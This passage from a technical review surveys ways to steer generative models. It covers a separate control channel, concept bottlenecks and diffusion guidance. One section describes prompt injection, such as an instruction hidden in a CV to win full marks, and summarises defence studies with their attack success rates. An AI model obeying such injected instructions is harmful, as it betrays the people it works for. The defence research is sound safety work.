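| Mancelle-3B | 0.317 |
| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned | 0.338 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.431 |
| Mancelle-400M | 0.154 |
| Control with 399 million parameters | 0.221 |
| Control with 286 million parameters | 0.213 |

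Castillo and colleagues attribute the gap between Mancelle-3B and Pythia to repeated data, since Mancelle-3B was trained on the same 54 billion tokens nearly ten times. Repetition is a poor explanation for the larger gap at 400 million parameters, because the control models were trained on the same documents for the same number of steps. A smaller decoder does not explain it either, since the 286-million-parameter control has an identical decoder and still scores higher.

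The cause may be a mismatch between training and use. In pretraining, the signals always describe the coming text correctly, but in use they are the model's own guesses. Mancelle-3B's score rose only from 0.317 to 0.349 when it received the correct signals for the benchmark answers. An earlier version that had not been fine-tuned on its own guesses reached 0.63 with correct signals. Correct signals partly reveal the answer, so the scores obtained with them are upper limits rather than fair measures of performance.

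Labelling the text also takes a lot of computation. It took 5 to 10 per cent of the computing budget for Mancelle-3B, and the share was that low only because the model was trained on the same labelled text repeatedly. Castillo and colleagues estimate that labelling enough text for a single pass would take about half as much computation as pretraining.

Steering from a sentence fails when the sentence describes the absence of a concept. The software matched such sentences to units for that concept, so the model expressed it more strongly. Reversing the sign of the signal works much better.

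The channel also carries only themes and features of text. A task such as "summarise this email" still has to go through the same text input as the email. If the email contains an instruction, Mancelle's encoder offers no obvious protection against it.

### The missing baseline

No baseline in the study receives the 844 units as ordinary tokens during pretraining. The closest is the version of Pythia trained on lists of units, but that training came after pretraining and used at most four units at a time. Mancelle has a separate channel, but it also differs from this baseline in when the labels were introduced and how much labelled text was used. The study therefore cannot show whether Mancelle's robustness comes from the channel or from early training on a large number of labels.

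The control models at 400 million parameters do not help with this question, since they never received the units at all.

### Marking the data

Other researchers have looked for ways to separate instructions from data that take less compute, starting from pretrained models. They mainly want to prevent prompt injection, in which a model obeys an instruction hidden in a document it should only process. For example, a job applicant might hide an instruction in a CV telling the model to give it full marks.

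*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to a flaw in early payphones. A tone of 2,600 hertz on the voice line signaled to the exchange that the caller had hung up, so anyone with the right toy whistle could make free calls. Telephone companies solved this by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Databases had a similar flaw when programs sent commands and data as one string.

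StruQ imitates such a separation inside a single stream of tokens. Ordinary software marks the instruction and the data as two sections with reserved tokens, and deletes anything in the data that looks like one of these markers, so an outsider cannot forge a new section. StruQ then fine-tunes the model on a mixture of normal examples and examples with a stray instruction in the data. When there is a stray instruction, the correct answer ignores it, which teaches the model to obey only the instruction section.

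On two 7-billion-parameter models, StruQ cut the success rate of hand-written injections from up to 96 per cent to at most 2 per cent. The strongest automatically optimised injections still succeeded in 56 to 58 per cent of cases, down from 97 to 99 per cent. The quality of ordinary answers hardly changed. Forged markers were thus a solvable problem, but the model could still mistake data for instructions. Chen and colleagues chose fine-tuning because they considered it impractical to train a model from scratch just for this purpose.

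*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) introduced a score for how well models tell instructions apart from data. The tester places an unrelated instruction either among the instructions, where the model should carry it out, or in the data, where it should not. None of the nine models tested had a dedicated mechanism for telling the two apart, and neither prompting nor fine-tuning reliably separated them without making the models less useful.

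*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) makes a small change to the architecture instead. A language model first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, which is normally the same wherever the token appears. ASIDE rotates the embeddings of all data tokens by 90 degrees, taking the numbers in pairs and turning each pair (a, b) into (−b, a), so that (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The rotation preserves the vector's length and adds no parameters, but a token can now be identified as data from its vector at every layer.

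The researchers added this rotation to pretrained models and fine-tuned them on about 52,000 ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same data with text markers and a prompt explaining which part was which. ASIDE raised the separation score by 12 to 44 percentage points, depending on the model. Averaged over the models, the success rate of injections in documents fell from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent on one benchmark and from 45.6 to 28.1 per cent on another. When the user attacked the model directly, the success rate fell by about 9 points on two benchmarks, by less than 3 on a third and not at all on a fourth.

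Because the training data were the same, these differences must come from the rotation. Zverev and colleagues also tested this directly by giving the injected words ordinary embeddings in a model trained with ASIDE, which then followed the injections almost twice as often. This is stronger evidence for an architectural cause than anything in the Mancelle study, and it comes from fine-tuning alone.

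How the data is marked also matters. An older method adds a learned vector to the data embeddings instead of rotating them as ASIDE does, and it barely improved on text markers. Under both methods, a simple classifier could tell data from instructions perfectly in the first layer, but in later layers its accuracy stayed higher with the rotation. Separating the two at the input helps only if the separation lasts through the later layers. ASIDE's tests covered single requests, where the software knows in advance which text is data, so they don't show how the method would work in a long conversation.

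### A channel added to a frozen model

Li (2026), in *System-Prompt Anchoring with Cross-Attention Layers*, tested a design closer to Mancelle's. Li froze an existing model and inserted five new blocks among its later layers. In each block, every token can draw information through cross-attention from the system prompt, the text in which a developer sets rules for the model before the user writes anything. The new blocks initially add nothing, so training starts from the original model's behaviour.

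Li first compared ten arrangements of blocks in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A few blocks spread over the last layers gave the best balance, though the best positions varied by task. Li then used this arrangement in Llama 3.1 8B and compared it with layers of the same size, added in the same places, but without special access to the system prompt. Li trained both versions on the same 50,000 general examples.

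| Test | Original model | Added layers without access | Added layers with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows explicit instructions (higher is better) | 71.2% | 61.7% | 69.1% |
| Keeps to the system prompt over several turns (higher is better) | 60.8% | 42.3% | 58.6% |
| Gives in to very long attacks (lower is better) | 10.0% | 38.1% | 25.0% |
| Obeys instructions hidden in tool results (lower is better) | 82.0% | 71.6% | 81.9% |

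Access to the system prompt clearly helped on the first three tests, but the original model did better on all three. The extra training had weakened the model's ability to follow instructions, and the new channel restored most of what was lost on the first two tests and about half on the third. On hidden instructions, the layers without access to the system prompt did best.

Li's channel is also less separate than Mancelle's. The system prompt gains an additional route into the network, but the user's text still uses all the ordinary routes, and Li warns that the method is not a hard security boundary. The poor results compared with the original model could come from this incomplete separation, from adding the channel late, or from the small and rather narrow set of examples. The study gives little reason to expect a late channel to work as well as Mancelle's, but with only one training run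 for each version, it does not show that a control channel needs pretraining.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

OpenAI has improved robustness without any channel. Its models learn an order of priority among the sources of text, with the company's system message first, then the developer, the user and finally the results of tools such as web searches. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the rule precisely. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies and Cᵢ the set of replies that the i-th source accepts. Going down the order, the permitted set becomes

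Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if any reply belongs to both sets

and otherwise stays at Bᵢ₋₁. Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN, the developer wants answers in French and the user asks for the PIN. The first two requirements leave all French replies without the PIN. No reply in that set satisfies the user, so the model ignores the user's request.

To teach this rule, Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning on simple tasks whose outcome a program can check. Another model kept producing new conflicting messages aimed at the current weaknesses of the model in training. Some tasks only looked forbidden, and refusing them counted as a failure, so the model could not succeed by refusing everything.

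GPT-5-Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, followed the order of priority in 84.1 per cent of cases before this training and 94.1 per cent afterwards, averaged over 16 benchmarks. Against human testers who adapted their attempts to the model, the figure rose from 63.8 to 88.2 per cent. Its performance in ordinary conversation declined slightly, with its win rate against an older OpenAI model falling from 71 to 66 per cent.

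The training examples can be easy to produce. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) pairs two instructions for processing a text and runs a short program for each to generate the reply the model should prefer and the one it should reject.

These gains come from training alone, and the model still processes all its input as one stream. They are evidence against the view that a shared input makes robust control impossible, although about one in eight attempts by human testers still succeeded. A model with this training and the steering instruction in its system message would probably be a stronger baseline for Mancelle than prompted Qwen, but Castillo and colleagues did not include one.

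## Can named concepts be built into a model's computation?

Mancelle has a separate input for control, but its text-generating network can still store concepts in any form that lowers the training loss. Some researchers want to specify that form too. They argue that steering vectors are unreliable because developers have to estimate them from activations in which many concepts overlap. They propose building a vector for each concept into the model instead of estimating it afterwards.

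### What overlap does to a steering vector

A network can represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions if their directions are only roughly perpendicular, which researchers call superposition. Suppose friendliness has the direction (1, 0) and flattery has (0.6, 0.8). Moving the activations 2 units towards friendliness then also moves them 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 units towards flattery. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives real examples. In some word embeddings, "doctor" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "nurse", and steering a language model towards positive sentiment also made it refuse fewer harmful requests.

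The vector itself can also be wrong, because difference-of-means steering picks up anything that differs between the two sets of examples. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out that other factors in the data can contaminate the result. For example, if the formal examples are also longer, the vector for formality partly encodes length.

Building a concept's vector into the model solves the problem of estimating it, but two built-in vectors can still overlap. Some overlap is useful. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) restates an old argument that related concepts should share part of their representation, because this lets a network apply what it learns about one to the other. Toxic text is usually negative in tone, so a model that represented toxicity and negative tone completely separately would not capture that connection.

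*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found that, in four ordinary models, the direction that best reveals an invented answer was almost perpendicular (78 to 83 degrees) to the direction that makes the model refuse to answer. Steering along the first direction would therefore have little effect on refusals.

Other findings weaken the case for building concepts in during pretraining. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that many different vectors can change the output in the same way, so nobody can tell which of them represents the concept. The vectors still steered reliably in the two models tested. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) reports that ordinary models also become easier to steer during pretraining, as their concepts become more separable. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026)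 proposes splitting a vector into its component concepts after training.

### A layer of named concepts

In *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) built named concepts into three kinds of image generator. They inserted a layer, called a concept bottleneck, that represents each named concept separately. Everything the generator produces depends on this layer's output.

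For each concept, such as smiling, the layer computes one vector for "present" (w⁺) and one for "absent" (w⁻). It also estimates the probability c that the concept is present, and passes on the mixture

w = c × w⁺ + (1 − c) × w⁻

If w⁺ is (2, 0), w⁻ is (0, 2) and c is 0.1, the mixture is (0.2, 1.8). A user who wants a smile sets c to 1, and the rest of the network receives (2, 0).

No list of concepts can describe a face completely, so the layer has one more vector for everything else. This creates a loophole, because the network could also store the smile in the extra vector, and then changing c would have little effect. Ismail and colleagues therefore train the model on three losses:

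total loss = usual loss + α × concept loss + β × overlap loss

The concept loss compares each c with a label. The overlap loss averages the absolute cosine similarity between each concept's vector and the extra vector. If the similarities for two concepts are 0.5 and −0.1, the loss is 0.3. This loss does not push the named concepts' vectors apart, so they can still overlap with one another.

To test control, the researchers collected 1,000 generated images that lacked a concept, turned the concept on and generated the images again. A classifier then counted how many showed it. These are the success rates for photographs of faces:

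| Generator | Control method | 8 concepts | 40 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | Best standard method | 9.2% | 2.9% |
| GAN | Concept bottleneck | 25.6% | 23.1% |
| Diffusion model | Best standard method | 7.2% | 5.4% |
| Diffusion model | Concept bottleneck | 13.8% | 12.6% |
| VAE | Standard method | 5.9% | 5.3% |
| VAE | Concept bottleneck | 16.3% | 15.5% |

A GAN (generative adversarial network) is trained to produce images that a second network cannot identify as fake, and a VAE (variational autoencoder) is trained to compress images and reconstruct them. The bottleneck handles many concepts much better than the standard methods do, but its highest success rate is only about one in four. On photographs of birds, its lead over the best standard method for GANs was small, at 21.3 per cent against 18.5 per cent.

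Most of the standard methods also used the labels during training, but fed them in as an extra input. The results therefore favour one built-in design over another and provide little evidence about whether building control in works better than adding it afterwards.

### From images to text

Steerling-8B applies the idea to a language model with 8 billion parameters. Its developer, Guide Labs, has a commercial interest in the approach: it calls itself a "product-focused research company" and offers the model through a product called Clarity. Julius Adebayo, the company's chief executive, and Aya Abdelsalam Ismail also led the work on image generators.

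*Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024) argues that reverse-engineering finished models has not produced systems that people can reliably steer. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on Steerling, gives reasons to expect this. A classifier may find a concept in a model's activations even if the model never uses it, and sparse autoencoders trained with different random seeds find different features. Ordinary training rewards only good predictions, so it does not push a network to organise its activations into concepts that people recognise.

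The company needed labels to train such a model, so Madsen and colleagues split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had a language model tag each passage for properties such as subject, purpose and tone. They merged about 500 million tags into more than 33,000 concepts, then trained a smaller model to label the whole pretraining corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens.

Steerling is a diffusion model that writes one block of 64 tokens after another and can fill the positions within a block in any order. The concept layer sits between the last transformer layer and the output. It splits the activations h at each position into three parts:

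h = k + u + ε

The known part k is the sum of the labelled concepts' vectors, each multiplied by an activation between 0 and 1. The unknown part u is a similar sum over about three times as many unnamed concepts, which the model learns by itself. The residual ε is whatever remains.

The model scores each possible token y by multiplying h by that token's output weights W, so the score splits in the same way:

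score(y) = k·W + u·W + ε·W

Suppose the text so far is "They talked about the", and football is the only active known concept, with an activation of 0.8. Its vector has length 1, and multiplying it by the output weights gives 3 for "goal", −1 for "meeting" and 0 for "weather". With invented numbers for the other parts, the scores are:

| Next word | Known | Unknown | Residual | Score | Probability |
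|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| goal | 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 67% |
| meeting | 0.8 × (−1) = −0.8 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 9% |
| weather | 0.8 × 0 = 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 24% |

The split between concepts and residual is always exact because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. Even a useless set of vectors would give an exact split. The important quantity is how much of the score comes from the concepts, and Madsen and colleagues use several training methods to increase it.

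One loss trains the model to recognise the labelled concepts. The labels apply to whole passages, so the model combines its activations for individual tokens into the probability that a concept appears at least once. If the activations at two tokens are 0.5 and 0.2, that probability is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. A second loss trains the unknown part to represent what the labelled concepts leave out, and a third discourages it from duplicating them. During pretraining, the correct labels often replace the model's predicted concepts, which gives the model less opportunity to encode other information in its predictions. The residual is also randomly dropped to discourage the model from relying on it.

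After midtraining, the known (named) and unknown (unnamed) concepts together supplied about 88 per cent of the total size of the contributions to a score, so we cannot tell from this figure how much the named concepts contribute. A forum post about the model, *Steerling-8B*, warns that training activations to match labels might make a model look interpretable without the concepts driving its decisions. Calculating contributions exactly at the output cannot settle this, because an ordinary transformer still controls which concepts become active. Madsen and colleagues do not claim to explain how it does so.

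The layer also does not eliminate overlap. More than 33,000 vectors cannot all be perpendicular in a space with a few thousand dimensions, and the third loss separates the known part only from the unknown part. Even that separation weakened after instruction tuning, and the measured dependence between the two parts rose from 1.55 to 2.86.

### Turning a concept up or down

To strengthen a concept, the software scales the concept's learned vector to length 1 and adds γ times the result to the activations at every position still to be filled. It repeats this at each layer from a chosen one onwards. This is ordinary activation steering, except that the vector comes from the model's own parameters.

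The same γ would affect some concepts more than others. Madsen and colleagues therefore set

γ = τ / (largest increase in any token's score per unit of the vector)

where τ is a target that applies to all concepts. If τ is 6, the football vector, which adds at most 3 to a score, gets a γ of 2. A concept that adds at most 1.5 gets a γ of 4. This equalises only the direct effect on the scores, since later layers also transform what the software adds.

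Suppressing a concept takes more care. The obvious method subtracts the concept's effect from every token's score, but subtracting a negative number raises the score. In the football example, "meeting" would gain a point simply because it is unlike football. When Madsen and colleagues tried this with a concept for publishing, it promoted unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". They therefore use a gate that subtracts only positive effects:

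new score = old score − s × max(0, effect of the concept)

With a suppression strength s of 1, the football example gives:

| Next word | Original | Plain subtraction | Gated subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| goal | 67% | 6% | 9% |
| meeting | 9% | 47% | 24% |
| weather | 24% | 47% | 67% |

Gated subtraction still makes "meeting" more likely, because the other words gain the probability taken from "goal". But "weather" remains about 2.7 times as likely as "meeting". Steerling combines this gate with a negative γ, which pushes the activations away from the concept.

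### Training the model to respond

Pretraining on labelled concepts did not make Steerling reliably steerable. Madsen and colleagues tested 72 concepts with a fixed prompt, and a language model scored the concept's presence and the text's quality from 0 to 2.

| Stage and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining, no control | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| After pretraining, prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
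| After pretraining, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After midtraining, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After pretraining, steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did, but it damaged the text so much that prompting did better overall. About a third of the concepts did not become active in the concept layer at any steering strength. Madsen and colleagues explain that pretraining had not included added vectors, so the model had not learned how to respond to them.

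They therefore added four short phases of steering practice to midtraining, each on about 400 million tokens. Labels marked the tokens that expressed a concept, and the software added the concept's vector at those positions. Two further losses trained the model to activate the concept and to favour its typical words. Across two otherwise identical runs of 10 billion tokens, the practice raised the harmonic mean from 1.09 to 1.19 with little change on general benchmarks.

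So part of Steerling's control comes from training done after pretraining, on roughly 0.1 per cent as many tokens. An ordinary model might also respond better to steering vectors after similar training. Madsen and colleagues did not test this. They compared steering Steerling with prompting it, but report no comparison with steering a matched ordinary model. They also included no text that opposed the concept and did not measure whether steering one concept changed neighbouring ones, so they did not test the main prediction of the overlap argument.

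### What the concept layer costs

The evidence on general ability is better, because Madsen and colleagues trained smaller autoregressive and diffusion models with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computation. With ten times as much computation, the loss of the autoregressive models fell by about 13 per cent without the layer and 15 per cent with it, and that of the diffusion models by 11 and 15 per cent. They conclude that the layer reduces general ability by a small amount that stays fixed as models scale.

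The steeper improvement is partly an artefact of using a fixed list of concepts. The layer makes up 89 per cent of a 10-million-parameter model but only 4 per cent of Steerling, so it burdens the smallest models most. A much longer list would increase that burden again. There is also no matching ordinary model at 8 billion parameters, so the researchers predicted Steerling's loss from the small concept models. Its actual loss was slightly worse than predicted, at 2.72 rather than 2.61.

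On seven benchmarks, Steerling averaged 51.6 per cent before instruction tuning. Six open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computation, averaged 57.8 per cent, though Steerling beat two of them, LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B. The gap was wider after instruction tuning, when Steerling averaged 33.6 per cent on six benchmarks and five such models averaged 45.4 per cent. Differences in data and fine-tuning could explain much of this, and neither comparison isolates the effect of the concept layer.

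### Adding the layer to a finished generator

Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, tested whether a concept bottleneck must be built into a generator from the start. They froze a trained image generator and inserted a small network at an intermediate point. The network's first half converts the generator's activations into scores for named concepts, plus 40 numbers for everything else, and its second half converts these back into activations.

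The small network learns to reproduce the original images, predict their concepts, and change an image correctly when someone changes a concept. Training it requires no labelled photographs, because an existing classifier labels the generator's own images.

Kulkarni and colleagues also tried a different way to set a concept. Starting from an image's activations, the software searches for a small change that makes the first half of the network predict the wanted concept. This search does not use the second half, so they built a simpler "concept controller" that leaves it out. The controller only reads concepts, and the images no longer pass through a bottleneck. These are the success rates for 8 face concepts and 10 bird concepts:

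| Method | Faces, GAN | Birds, GAN | Faces, diffusion | Birds, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck built in | 25.6% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 14.8% |
| Bottleneck added, concept set directly | 47.1% | 19.9% | 23.1% | 25.8% |
| Bottleneck added, with search | 59.9% | 45.1% | 37.5% | 37.3% |
| Controller without bottleneck, with search | 50.8% | 49.3% | 41.8% | 45.4% |

The added versions usually steer better, and the controller is best in three of the four columns. A model can therefore control named concepts well without having to pass the image through them.

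Adding control to an existing generator also takes less computing time than building it in. For StyleGAN2, a high-quality GAN, the built-in version took 50 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 14 for the added bottleneck and 6 for the controller. For a diffusion model, the times were 240, 29.5 and 8.3 hours.

The built-in bottleneck reduced image quality less than the added one, and the controller did not reduce it at all. On a standard measure where lower is better, StyleGAN2's score rose from 9.0 to 9.1 with the built-in bottleneck and from 7.66 to 9.52 with the added one. Some of this gap may come from differences in set-up, because Kulkarni and colleagues could not reproduce the built-in results with the released code and used the published figures instead. Their results also depend on a good classifier. With labels from a general image-and-text model, the added bottleneck's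 success rate on StyleGAN2 fell from 40 to 21 per cent.

### Settings that look right and fail

A concept layer can also fail without warning. In *The Illusion of Control*, Bing and Shao (2026) fine-tuned pretrained language models to write restaurant reviews from a short list of numbers, the concept code. Separate parts of the code represent sentiment, cuisine, tense and the writer's gender. During training, an encoder computes the code from an existing review. When a user asks for a new review, there is no text to encode, so the system has to find a code some other way.

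Searching for a code that the model's own classifiers label with the desired attributes can lead to codes unlike any the text generator was trained on. Suppose a classifier gives a code z a probability of σ(2z) of being positive, and the codes of real positive reviews lie near 1. A code of 1 scores 0.88, but a code of 10 scores almost 1, so the search moves towards 10.

This happened in every model tested. The search found codes that the classifiers scored as having the requested attributes, and the training metrics looked good, but the generated reviews matched those attributes only about as often as expected by chance (42.5 per cent). The codes were three to seven times as far from the training codes as codes that worked, and the text often became repetitive or went off topic.

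Bing and Shao then replaced the search with a small network that predicts the average training code for the requested labels. They did not retrain the language models. The table gives the average accuracy over the four attributes, for combinations that the models had seen in training:

| How the system sets the code | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
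| Search using the classifiers | 43.0% | 41.5% |
| The same search, kept near the training codes | 57.5% | 52.9% |
| Average code for the requested labels | 67.7% | 81.7% |

The failure therefore came from how the system set the concepts rather than from the bottleneck itself. Steerling's unresponsive concepts seem similar, since there too the software put the network into a state that training had not covered. Bing and Shao's results do not show how often this happens in other designs, and their tests with several attributes used models of at most 3 billion parameters.

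Even with the better setting, the bottleneck did worse than control codes in the style of CTRL, which simply put the labels in the text. On a GPT-2 model with 355 million parameters, the bottleneck reached 61.5 per cent for a combination of attributes absent from the training data, while control codes reached 68.3 per cent.

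## Does the answer differ for images, proteins and robot actions?

Concept bottlenecks in image generators usually steered better when added after the generator was trained, whereas safety tags in language models worked better when included in pretraining. Results for one kind of output may therefore not apply to another. Developers of image generators, protein models and robot controllers differ in how many labelled examples they can get and how well they can predict what users will want to control.

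### Pushing an image towards its label

At each step of removing noise, a diffusion model's output amounts to a direction, namely the small change to the noisy image xₜ that would raise its probability fastest. This direction is the gradient of log p(xₜ), written ∇ log p(xₜ). Applying Bayes' rule gives the direction for images with the attribute a:

∇ log p(xₜ | a) = ∇ log p(xₜ) + ∇ log p(a | xₜ)

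In classifier guidance, the diffusion model supplies the first term and a separate classifier supplies the second. The overall probability of the attribute, p(a), drops out because it does not depend on the image, so there is no need to calculate the intractable sum. But the classifier's task is still difficult, because it has to predict from a noisy image what the finished one will show, much as FUDGE's classifier does with unfinished text. Developers therefore train it on images with different amounts of noise. The hardness proof by Gupta and colleagues implies that no efficient classifier can make this prediction well in every case.

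A user can strengthen the control by multiplying the classifier's term by a weight. Suppose the model's direction for one pixel is 0.2 and the classifier's is 0.3. A weight of 1 gives 0.5 and a weight of 2 gives 0.8. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) reports that Dhariwal and Nichol got higher scores for image quality this way, but less variety. Their best results came from guiding a model already trained with labels. In theory, a model trained without labels should do just as well with a weight larger by 1.

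Ho and Salimans, who wrote the 2022 paper, replaced the classifier with a second prediction from the diffusion model itself. If d₁ is the model's direction with the label and d₀ its direction without, classifier-free guidance follows

d₁ + s(d₁ − d₀)

where s sets the strength. With d₁ = 0.5 and d₀ = 0.2, the difference of 0.3 takes the classifier's place, and s = 1 gives 0.8 again. Zhou and Van de Cruys applied the same rule to the log-probabilities of LLaDA. The target is p(x) × p(a | x)^(1+s), so s = 2 corresponds to a power of 3 in the restaurant example. When s is above 0, the method only approximates this target, because sharpening a distribution and then adding noise gives a different result from adding noise first.

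A single network makes both predictions, with and without the label, after training with the label hidden in, for instance, 10 per cent of the examples. *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (2025) explains that this avoids the need to train a separate classifier, and *Generative Models* (2026) adds that the images are also much better in practice. However, the network has to run twice at every step.

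Classifier-free guidance therefore combines built-in and added control. A user can change s at any time, but only to strengthen labels or captions that the model learned in pretraining. With classifier guidance, a developer can add an attribute that nobody thought of before pretraining, if there are enough examples to train a classifier.

### Training the push into the model

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Generation Without Guidance*, trained image models to produce the guided direction in a single run. No collection of "guided" images exists to train on, so they rearranged the formula. If g is the guided direction and b = 1/(1 + s), then

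d₁ = b × g + (1 − b) × d₀

Ordinary labelled images are enough to train d₁, the left-hand side. Guidance-free training computes the mixture on the right and adjusts the network until the mixture fits those images. In the one-pixel example, when s = 1, b is 0.5 and the network must output 0.8, since 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The researchers picked b at random for each training example and gave it to the network as an extra input. The user later sets b instead of s.

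They trained some models this way from the start and fine-tuned others after ordinary training. The table gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better.

| Method | DiT-B/2 (diffusion) | MAR-B (masked) | LlamaGen-L (autoregressive) | VAR-d16 (autoregressive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels in training, no guidance | 44.8 | 4.17 | 19.0 | 11.97 |
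| Classifier-free guidance | 9.72 | 2.27 | 3.06 | 3.36 |
| Guidance-free, by fine-tuning | 10.9 | 2.39 | 2.88 | 3.28 |
| Guidance-free, from the start | 9.04 | 2.27 | 2.52 | 3.42 |

Labels in pretraining were not enough by themselves. Every model needed the extra push, including the two autoregressive ones, and having the push mattered far more than when the model learned it. Training from the start did slightly better than fine-tuning on three of the four models. As in the safety studies, the models that started early also got more of the special training, since fine-tuning usually lasted only 1 to 5 per cent as long as pretraining.

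FID measures realism and variety, not whether a picture matches its label. The inception score comes closer to measuring that, because it is higher when a classifier can confidently identify what each picture shows. For DiT-B/2, the score was 30.7 without guidance, 161.5 with classifier-free guidance, 128.5 with fine-tuning and 166.6 with guidance-free training from the start. On this model, fine-tuning therefore raised the inception score by about three quarters as much as classifier-free guidance did.

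Chen and colleagues had the resources to train only the smaller models from scratch. They fine-tuned DiT-XL/2, a larger diffusion model, for 2 per cent of the pretraining epochs and reached an FID of 1.99, compared with 2.11 for classifier-free guidance and 9.34 with neither method. Guidance-free training takes up to about a fifth more computation per update but halves the computation needed to generate an image, so it reduces total computation for a model that many people use.

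The input b sets how strongly a model follows a label or caption it has already learned. It may not help with requests that the model misinterprets, such as those for a specific number of objects, which image models got wrong in earlier tests.

ControlNet, a method from 2023, adds a new kind of control signal, such as an outline, a depth map or a human pose, to a finished image model. It freezes the original network and trains a copy of part of it to process the new input. The copy feeds into the original through layers whose weights start at zero, so training begins from the original model's behaviour, as with the blocks Li inserted into Llama. ControlNet gave users control over layout in models that had been trained only with captions. This counts against the view that developers must plan for every control before pretraining, but leaves open whether a model trained on outlines from the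 start would follow them more closely.

### Two hundred measurements of a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids of 20 kinds, so a chain of 100 has 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences. Engineers look for sequences with high "fitness", meaning whatever property they want, such as brightness or reaction speed. They have to measure fitness in a laboratory, which often limits them to a few hundred or a thousand sequences per round.

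Yang, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Generative Models with Experimental Data for Protein Fitness Optimization*, asked what works best with few labels. They studied TrpB, an enzyme in which they let 15 of 389 positions vary, and CreiLOV, a fluorescent protein in which all 119 positions could vary. For each protein, they trained several diffusion models on related natural proteins and fine-tuned an existing protein language model on similar data. They then steered each model with 200 labelled sequences and repeated this with ten different sets.

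To guide the diffusion models, they trained a small network f to predict fitness from the labelled sequences. The target had the same form as in reward training:

p(x) × exp(f(x)/β)

In one version, the diffusion model changes one amino acid at a time and gives each possible change a rate. Classifier guidance multiplies that rate by

exp((f(new) − f(old))/β)

When 1/β is 2.5, a change that raises predicted fitness from 1.0 to 1.4 becomes e¹ (about 2.7) times as likely. A second method, DAPS, uses the diffusion model to estimate the finished sequence, revises that estimate with the predictor, adds some noise back and repeats the cycle. Its predictor only has to score finished sequences. A third, NOS, adjusts the model's internal activations to raise predicted fitness.

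Yang and colleagues steered the language model by direct preference optimisation, ranking sequences by their measured fitness. This method worked poorly on CreiLOV, and on TrpB it steered well at only one of the settings they tried. Most of the guided diffusion models produced fitter sequences, and classifier guidance and DAPS gave the strongest control. NOS was weaker, though the researchers acknowledge that better settings might have helped both NOS and preference optimisation. Stronger guidance reduced the variety of the sequences, as it does with images.

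Guidance also took less time and tuning. Each diffusion model trained in less than an hour on one GPU and each guidance experiment took minutes, while training the language models took several hours. Classifier guidance has one setting to tune, its strength, but preference optimisation has several, and its training needs close monitoring.

In a second experiment, the researchers simulated a laboratory campaign. They generated 100 sequences per round, added the sequences' scores to the training data and trained ten predictors, then guided each new sequence with one of the ten, chosen at random. Where the predictors disagree, this produces different kinds of sequence. Guidance again beat preference optimisation. Using ten predictors helped only a little, raising the best CreiLOV score from 5.55 to 5.61 in one comparison.

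These results do not show that guidance is better than fine-tuning in general, because Yang and colleagues guided only diffusion models and fine-tuned only a language model on the labels. The difference could come from either the steering method or the model. The labelled sequences also came from one of the diffusion models, and the language model generated fragments of varying length, which the researchers had to align with the original protein before filling the gaps. Separating the causes would require guiding the language model, for instance with FUDGE, and fine-tuning a diffusion model on the same labels.

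The fitness scores are another weak point because they came from a separate predictor rather than laboratory tests of the new sequences. The predictor was trained on 75,618 measurements for TrpB and 6,842 for CreiLOV. Yang and colleagues had checked it only on variants similar to the original protein, but the best CreiLOV sequences differed from the original at 66 of 119 positions on average. The researchers reduced scores by 1 per cent for each mutation beyond a threshold, or about 17 per cent for 66 mutations. Nobody knows whether this is enough, and they advise comparing the methods with one another rather than trusting the absolute scores.

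### Guidance and fine-tuning on the same protein models

*ProteinGuide* (Xiong, Gaur and colleagues, 2026) removes the first of these problems by guiding and fine-tuning the same models. It proves that masked language models, masked diffusion models and any-order autoregressive models have equivalent training objectives, so a guidance method designed for one works for the others. This is further evidence that the order in which a model generates its output matters less for control than LeCun's argument suggests.

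They object that fine-tuning, which continues training on a set of good examples, concentrates the model on similar proteins. It may also overwrite general knowledge, such as what keeps a protein stable, and it ignores how good each example was. They accept that fine-tuning is probably sufficient for designing proteins similar to the examples.

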